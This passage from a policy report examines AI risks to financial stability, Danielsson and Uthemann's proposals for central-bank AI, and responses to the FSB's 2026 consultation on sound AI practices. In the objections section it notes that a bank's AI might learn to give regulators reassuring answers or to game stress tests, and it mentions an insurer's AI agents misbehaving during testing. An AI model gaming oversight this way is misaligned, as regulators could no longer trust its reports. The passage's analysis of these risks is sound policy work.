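Central bank lending changes the choice in the game more than any other tool, but it is also the tool that speed disrupts most. In Danielsson's timetable, AI reacts within seconds and banks withdraw liquidity within minutes to hours, but the policy response takes days to weeks. Central banks also like to leave some doubt about when they will lend, so that banks do not count on it. The ESRB committee largely agrees with Danielsson. Citing him and Uthemann, it says central banks may need to lend much faster and to more kinds of institution, and may even use AI to manage the lending.

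Overseeing critical suppliers would do little to stop a fast run, and Ross and colleagues' results suggest that it would not reduce correlation much either. Authorities also have little power over these suppliers. The ESRB committee notes that AI providers fall outside the remit of EU macroprudential authorities because they are not financial institutions, and that most are based outside the EU. The EU's rules on critical technology suppliers cover cloud services, but they are designed to keep those services running and do not deal with the systemic risks that suppliers create. The committee suggests making AI providers bear some of the losses, but says the law would first have to make clear who is responsible for the harm AI causes.

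Its claim that existing tools are likely sufficient is therefore weaker than it sounds. It says in the same passage that concentrated providers, uniform models and more cyber attacks "may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". Recalibrating existing tools would help with faster withdrawals but would do little about correlated risks.

The Bank of England has also moved some way towards Danielsson's position. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, welcomed responsible adoption of AI. But according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that requiring a person to approve every action was unlikely to be realistic.

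### Cyber attacks during a crisis

Lending also depends on payment systems, which a cyberattack could disable. Bailey's August 2026 letter was about how AI is changing cyber risk. Danielsson argues that the effect of an attack depends on the state of the financial system at the time. In calm conditions, a bank that cannot make payments has a costly technical problem, but on 1 October 2008, soon after Lehman Brothers failed, other banks might have taken a missing payment as a sign that the bank was insolvent and stopped lending to it.

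Danielsson calls this a "double coincidence", but an attacker can arrange it by watching funding costs and market volatility and waiting for signs of stress. A hostile state could even create the stress first, for example with a false report that a bank is failing. So authorities should not judge a type of attack harmless just because banks have coped with it many times in calm markets. Extra capital would help a bank bear the losses but would not restart payments.

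### What Danielsson and Uthemann propose

Their first proposal is that authorities acquire their own AI systems and put their financial stability staff in charge of them, instead of leaving AI to the IT or data department. The ESRB committee makes a similar recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, a February 2025 column, Danielsson proposes outsourcing, since most authorities could not match private systems alone. He admits that this makes authorities dependent on suppliers and may stop staff from building their own skills.

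The second is a direct link between official and private AI. A central bank's system could query each bank's system about how it would respond to a given fall in prices, combine the answers, and look for the point at which many would sell. It could then test different interventions. This could be a real improvement on the periodic reports and conversations regulators now rely on, and it would produce information about behaviour under stress that historical data lack.

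The third is lending that starts automatically when a market indicator crosses a set level. If banks' systems can predict that the central bank will step in once prices fall by a certain amount, they gain nothing by coordinating on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a more ambitious version, in which the central bank's AI tests possible responses during a crisis and carries out the best one, by itself or under human supervision.

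There are several objections, some of which they raise themselves:

- **Data.** Legal restrictions stop authorities from pooling confidential data. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This may get around the restrictions, but it does not supply the missing examples of crises.
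- **Accountability.** It is unclear who answers for a decision by a regulator's AI, or how a bank could challenge one that nobody can explain. Danielsson and Uthemann raised this problem in their earlier paper but have not solved it. It becomes more serious when the decision is to lend large amounts of public money.
- **Moral hazard.** Banks may take more risk if they know that help is certain. Danielsson and Uthemann would require collateral agreed in advance and lend less than its market value. In the game, though, only generous help removes the reason to run, and generous help is also what encourages risk-taking.
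- **Gaming.** Traders might push prices down to the trigger on purpose. A bank's AI might likewise learn to give reassuring answers to the regulator's questions, as it might learn to pass a stress test.

Wrong-way risk is also a problem for the more ambitious version. If AI is least reliable in crises, a central bank has the same reason as a bank to distrust it then. Simple triggers with limits fixed in advance avoid much of this problem, because people can debate the rule beforehand and do not have to rely on a model's judgement during the crisis. But a simple rule may also take effect at the wrong time, and traders can study it.

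### Whether Danielsson is criticising the FSB

Danielsson's August 2026 slides list five common concerns about AI in finance: correlated positions, cyber attacks, model risk, speed, and a debt-financed fall in AI asset prices. He says that a list of triggers "is not a systemic-risk analysis". The first three concerns resemble vulnerabilities in the FSB's 2024 report, but the slides do not name the FSB. His remark would not fit that report very well, since the FSB listed vulnerabilities, not triggers.

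Danielsson's columns are just as general. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, first published in November 2025, he complains that much of "the authorities'" analysis of AI still relies on methods from before AI. The February 2025 column criticises unnamed commentators who see AI as business as usual. Neither column mentions the FSB, and the 2025 journal paper names it once, among bodies that have recognised the issue. Citing Danielsson as a direct critic of the FSB would therefore be wrong, although his complaint about "the authorities" may well include it.

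Most of Danielsson's proposals are for central banks and supervisors, but the FSB could help with one obstacle he describes. He would like authorities in several countries to share an AI system for monitoring global risks, and says that restrictions on sharing data prevent it.

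## Whether the Board's response has been too slow and too weak

Danielsson's complaints are about authorities in general. Much of the direct criticism of the FSB's own work comes from replies to its 2026 consultation on sound practices. Many of these replies share the title *Response to Consultation*.

The FSB lists 123 respondents, 17 of whom are individuals. Most of the others are banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies, trade associations, consultants and software companies. Some, such as the AI assurance firm EthicAI, sell services that a bank might buy to follow the practices. Better Markets and Finance Watch, a European campaign group, are among the few that speak for the public. None of the largest AI developers or cloud companies appears on the list, although respondents could ask the FSB not to publish their replies, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound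 practices for the responsible adoption of AI*.

The replies are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion in finance, because respondents chose themselves and some views appear more than once. UK Finance (2026) said several of its member firms were also replying directly or through international associations, while the International Capital Market Association (ICMA, 2026), which has more than 630 members, sent one reply. Better Markets complained that consultations like this one draw replies "overwhelmingly from the regulated industry and its vendors", and asked the FSB to seek out consumer, labour and civil-rights groups.

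### Pace

The case that the FSB has been slow rests mainly on its own publications. Its first report on AI warned about shared models and data, but its second came seven years later. In 2025 it still described monitoring as "at an early stage", and the practices it drafted in 2026 were not designed for frontier AI. Yet Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* points out that concern about the cyber risks of advanced AI was already growing by then, partly because Anthropic had announced its Mythos system.

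The FSB has moved faster since 2024. It published three reports on AI in 23 months and finished the practices about 12 weeks after comments closed. It was also ahead of some of its members. Better Markets notes that when US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Two months later, the FSB's draft covered both. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, who led the work, acknowledged that frontier models were changing quickly and said the practices should help firms adopt AI responsibly as this happens.

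The shortage of data is a weaker defence, because national authorities could try to make their voluntary surveys compulsory. The FSB can only encourage them to do so. The FSB's members therefore seem to bear most of the blame for the shortage, but they also decide what the FSB does.

The FSB's reply to the charge of slowness on frontier AI is Bailey's letter of August 2026, which came less than three months after the consultation opened. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern and said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Bailey also warned that AI companies and large cloud providers increasingly invest in one another, which could spread a shock across markets and borders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

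The warning was fairly prompt, but it left the action to others. Financial regulators do not generally decide when a technology company may release a model, so an appeal to governments may have been the most the FSB could do about releases. It has more influence over how banks prepare for attacks that use such models, and it could have added specific advice on that.

The UK Treasury Committee's "wait-and-see" charge was a similar complaint, but the committee was judging British regulators, not the FSB.

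Among respondents, Finspector asked for a regular refresh of the practices, and Better Markets for a review at least every 18 to 24 months. With a 24-month gap, the FSB would not have to revisit its October 2026 text until October 2028, which is a long time in AI. Better Markets also wanted a review after any significant jump in capabilities or AI-related incident, and these triggers would probably matter more than the schedule.

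### Voluntary practices

Finance Watch told the FSB that voluntary adoption "will be insufficient". It wants the FSB to work with its members on regulatory and supervisory standards, which each country would then write into law.

Finance Watch bases this on the argument that financial regulation depends on finding the cause of each decision, so that someone can be held accountable for it. It says AI works from correlations in its training data and often cannot clearly explain its decisions, so customers and regulators may miss errors, bias or systemic risks.

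This argument is too sweeping. Lenders and insurers used statistical correlations long before modern AI, and regulators found ways to supervise them. It also mainly supports rules on explanation and accountability, which are only part of what the 12 practices cover. Finance Watch left the FSB's questions about the individual practices blank, so its reply does not identify which practices should become law.

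Better Markets accepted that the FSB's mandate limits what it can do, but objected to offering firms a "menu" of practices. It argued that a firm with a commercial reason to move fast can pick the practices it already follows, and the document then "validates whatever an institution was already doing". Better Markets asked the FSB to describe the practices as a minimum and to invite national authorities to turn them into supervisory expectations "with teeth".

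It also suggested that those expectations could include making a named senior person answer for every important or high-risk use of AI. The firm could not pass that responsibility to a supplier, and the person would remain responsible even if nobody could explain a particular decision. For AI agents that handle customers' money, Better Markets wanted a strong presumption against full autonomy, and the firm would have to justify any exception.

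Ekrem N, an independent respondent, thought the overall design was right but saw a gap in how boards would apply it. "A tolerance with no defined consequence is not a control," he wrote. If a board declares only that it has a low appetite for dependence on one AI supplier, nobody has to do anything as a result. The board could instead require the chief operating officer to present a plan once one supplier supports 40% of the bank's critical uses (an invented figure), which would provide an indicator, a trigger and a responsible person. A bank could adopt a rule like this without any change in the law, and a supervisor could check whether the bank had followed it.

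The FSB has no binding powers, which is the usual reply to critics who want it to do more. That reply is incomplete, because the FSB has made formal recommendations to authorities on other subjects without such powers. It did so for stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to hold a steady value) in 2023, and Basar reports that it is still supporting the implementation of those recommendations. It could have made similar recommendations on AI to its members and then reviewed their progress, but it published a reference document for firms instead.

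This fits a wider shift at the FSB from developing policy to monitoring and implementing reforms that members had already agreed, which Bailey (2025) announced in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Finance Watch was therefore asking for new standards when the FSB had recently decided to put less effort into writing them.

The FSB's response also depends on its members' preferences. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee behind the practices. In July 2026 she argued for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk uses of AI and said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation, according to Campbell's *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch* (2026). Her speech suggests that binding international standards are unlikely soon. It does not contradict Better Markets,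 because a lighter touch on low-risk uses is compatible with strict rules for dangerous ones.

A better reply to the charge of weakness is that voluntary guidance often becomes less voluntary in practice. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors, and advises financial firms to compare their own governance with them and keep a central inventory of AI systems. Linklaters, another law firm, also thinks supervisors may use the practices as a benchmark. If they are right, banks may find the practices hard to ignore, at least in countries whose supervisors take them up. The final practices are less than two months old, so it is too early to know how many supervisors will do so.

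### Advice to firms about a risk that no firm can see

Even if every firm followed the practices perfectly, Better Markets thinks the largest risks could remain. Its reply makes the argument in several places, and it can be set out as follows:

1. Correlated selling is a property of the financial system. Each firm's model may be accurate and well governed, and the firms may still all sell together.
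2. A firm can examine its own models and suppliers, but it cannot see most of what other firms use or how their systems would react.
3. A firm has limited reason to reduce the risk even if it knows about it, because much of the harm falls on others.
4. The FSB addressed the practices to individual firms.
5. The practices therefore cannot control correlated selling on their own, and an authority that can see many firms must monitor it.

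The claim about incentives matters most for the dispute over voluntary practices. In a hypothetical example, each of 20 banks could pay $2 million a year more for a less common model, and each switch would reduce expected crisis losses by $0.5 million at every one of the 20 banks. A switch would save the banks $10 million in total, but the bank that paid for it would save only $0.5 million and end up $1.5 million worse off. No bank would switch on its own, though each would gain $8 million if all of them did. Even a well-run bank that understood the risk perfectly would face the same choice.

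However, a bank whose model differs from other banks' models may be able to buy cheaply when those banks sell. If it expected to make more than $1.5 million a year that way, it would have a reason to switch after all. So private incentives may preserve some variety, particularly among investors who can wait, but they will be weaker for a bank that needs cash during a run.

The claim about what firms can see is also slightly too strong. A bank can find out that its supplier is popular and ask the supplier about its other customers, but the bank still cannot add up everyone's trades.

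Good practice at each firm could even make firms more alike. The FSB's practices include choosing models that suit the firm's needs and risks. If 20 banks do this carefully, they may settle on the same few capable models. They may also use controls such as kill switches at the same time.

Better Markets included interactions between different firms' AI agents among the risks that no single firm can see. For example, one bank's agent might respond to a fall in bond prices by withdrawing a deposit from a second bank. If the second bank's agent sells bonds to raise the cash, prices fall again and the first agent withdraws more. Both agents could have passed their own banks' tests, because neither bank tested its agent against the other's. RGP, a consulting firm, complained more generally that the FSB's draft supported the benefits of AI with detailed case studies but covered the risks largely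 in generalised bullet points.

Unlike those who thought the FSB had neglected the wider system, EthicAI said the FSB's treatment of system-level risk went further than most published frameworks. The FSB had also proposed indicators for monitoring AI in a separate 2025 document for authorities. It is reasonable to give firms and authorities different documents, and a bank still needs advice on testing its models.

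Better Markets did not really dispute this, but it called the firm-level practices "necessary but not sufficient" and asked the FSB to update the monitoring report, which it misdated to 2024. It wanted the update to focus on the concentration of models, data and suppliers across the system, and on sector-wide scenario exercises.

The scenario exercises look like the better of these two requests. Kohli found that the concentration of AI providers did not help predict the worst selling, so an authority could measure concentration accurately and still miss the danger. A joint exercise could show how different firms' systems react to the same shock, provided firms run the systems they actually use.

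The criticism is therefore strongest when applied to both documents together. The FSB gave firms 12 fairly detailed practices but gave authorities just a set of indicators and encouragement to use them, even though only authorities can collect the information needed to detect correlated behaviour.

### Industry's case for flexibility

Large trade associations mostly supported the draft and worried that it might become stricter. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) broadly agreed with the FSB's account of benefits and risks. It wanted the final version to remain principles-based, proportionate to risk and technology-neutral, and did not want authorities to turn the practices or case studies into prescriptive requirements. UK Finance broadly supported the draft and said it was not proposing additional requirements. GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption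 proposals* reports that the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance also generally supported the non-prescriptive approach, but suggested changes to definitions, case studies and particular practices.

These groups have an interest in avoiding new obligations, but their arguments deserve an answer. Detailed rules for one kind of AI may soon be out of date. A case study shows what worked at one firm, and a supervisor who treated it as a requirement could force a small insurer to copy controls designed for a global bank. GFMA also urged the FSB to coordinate with other standard-setting bodies so that multinational firms do not face conflicting rules.

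GFMA welcomed the FSB's point that failing to adopt AI can create risks too. Better Markets agreed, giving the example of fraud and financial-crime monitoring. A rule that delayed a good fraud detector would let some fraud go undetected, even if it also prevented some bad uses of AI.

There is also a financial-stability argument for flexibility. If every supervisor required the same method of choosing and controlling models, firms might become more alike. Danielsson makes a similar criticism of capital rules. But this only supports letting firms meet a requirement in different ways, not letting them skip it, and it is no reason for authorities to avoid collecting data.

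The two sides partly agree. Better Markets called technology-neutral drafting based on outcomes "the correct choice" for a field that changes so quickly, but it worried that firms would use flexibility to justify inaction and proportionality to justify doing less. It wanted minimum controls to depend on the risk of each use, whatever the firm's size. A small lender that lets AI approve nearly all its loans would then need strong controls on that system, though it might need few elsewhere.

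### What changed in the final version

The FSB kept the basic design in October 2026. The table compares some of the requests with the final practices as DIGIT describes them.

| Request | Respondent | Final practices |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the approach flexible | GFMA, UK Finance | Firms can adapt the practices to their size, complexity and risks |
| Develop binding standards | Finance Watch | The practices are still voluntary |
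| Review the practices regularly | Better Markets, Finspector | The FSB promises updates as AI develops, but DIGIT mentions no schedule |
| Base minimum controls on the risk of the use, not the size of the firm | Better Markets | Controls may depend on both |
| Include cases in which something went wrong | Better Markets | In at least one case, a life insurer's AI agents misbehaved during testing |

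Industry got most of what it wanted, but the draft was already voluntary and flexible, so this does not prove that industry changed the FSB's mind. In slides for an outreach event on 7 July, before comments closed, the FSB repeated that it did not intend to set an international standard. Finance Watch was asking for a different kind of document from the one the FSB intended to produce.

The critics had more success on points that fitted the existing design. The FSB's additions included material on agentic AI and outside suppliers. Better Markets had raised both subjects, though other respondents may have too. Better Markets had also complained that only one case study in the draft showed a firm holding back from using AI. The life insurer's test is closer to what Better Markets wanted, because it shows a firm finding a problem before the problem could do damage.

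The advice is still for individual firms, while the risk is to the whole system. The practice on outside suppliers leaves each firm to consider concentration in its own supply chain. The practice on cyber security includes sharing information about threats, but nothing in DIGIT's list of the 12 practices would lead a firm to find out whether its models behave like its competitors'.
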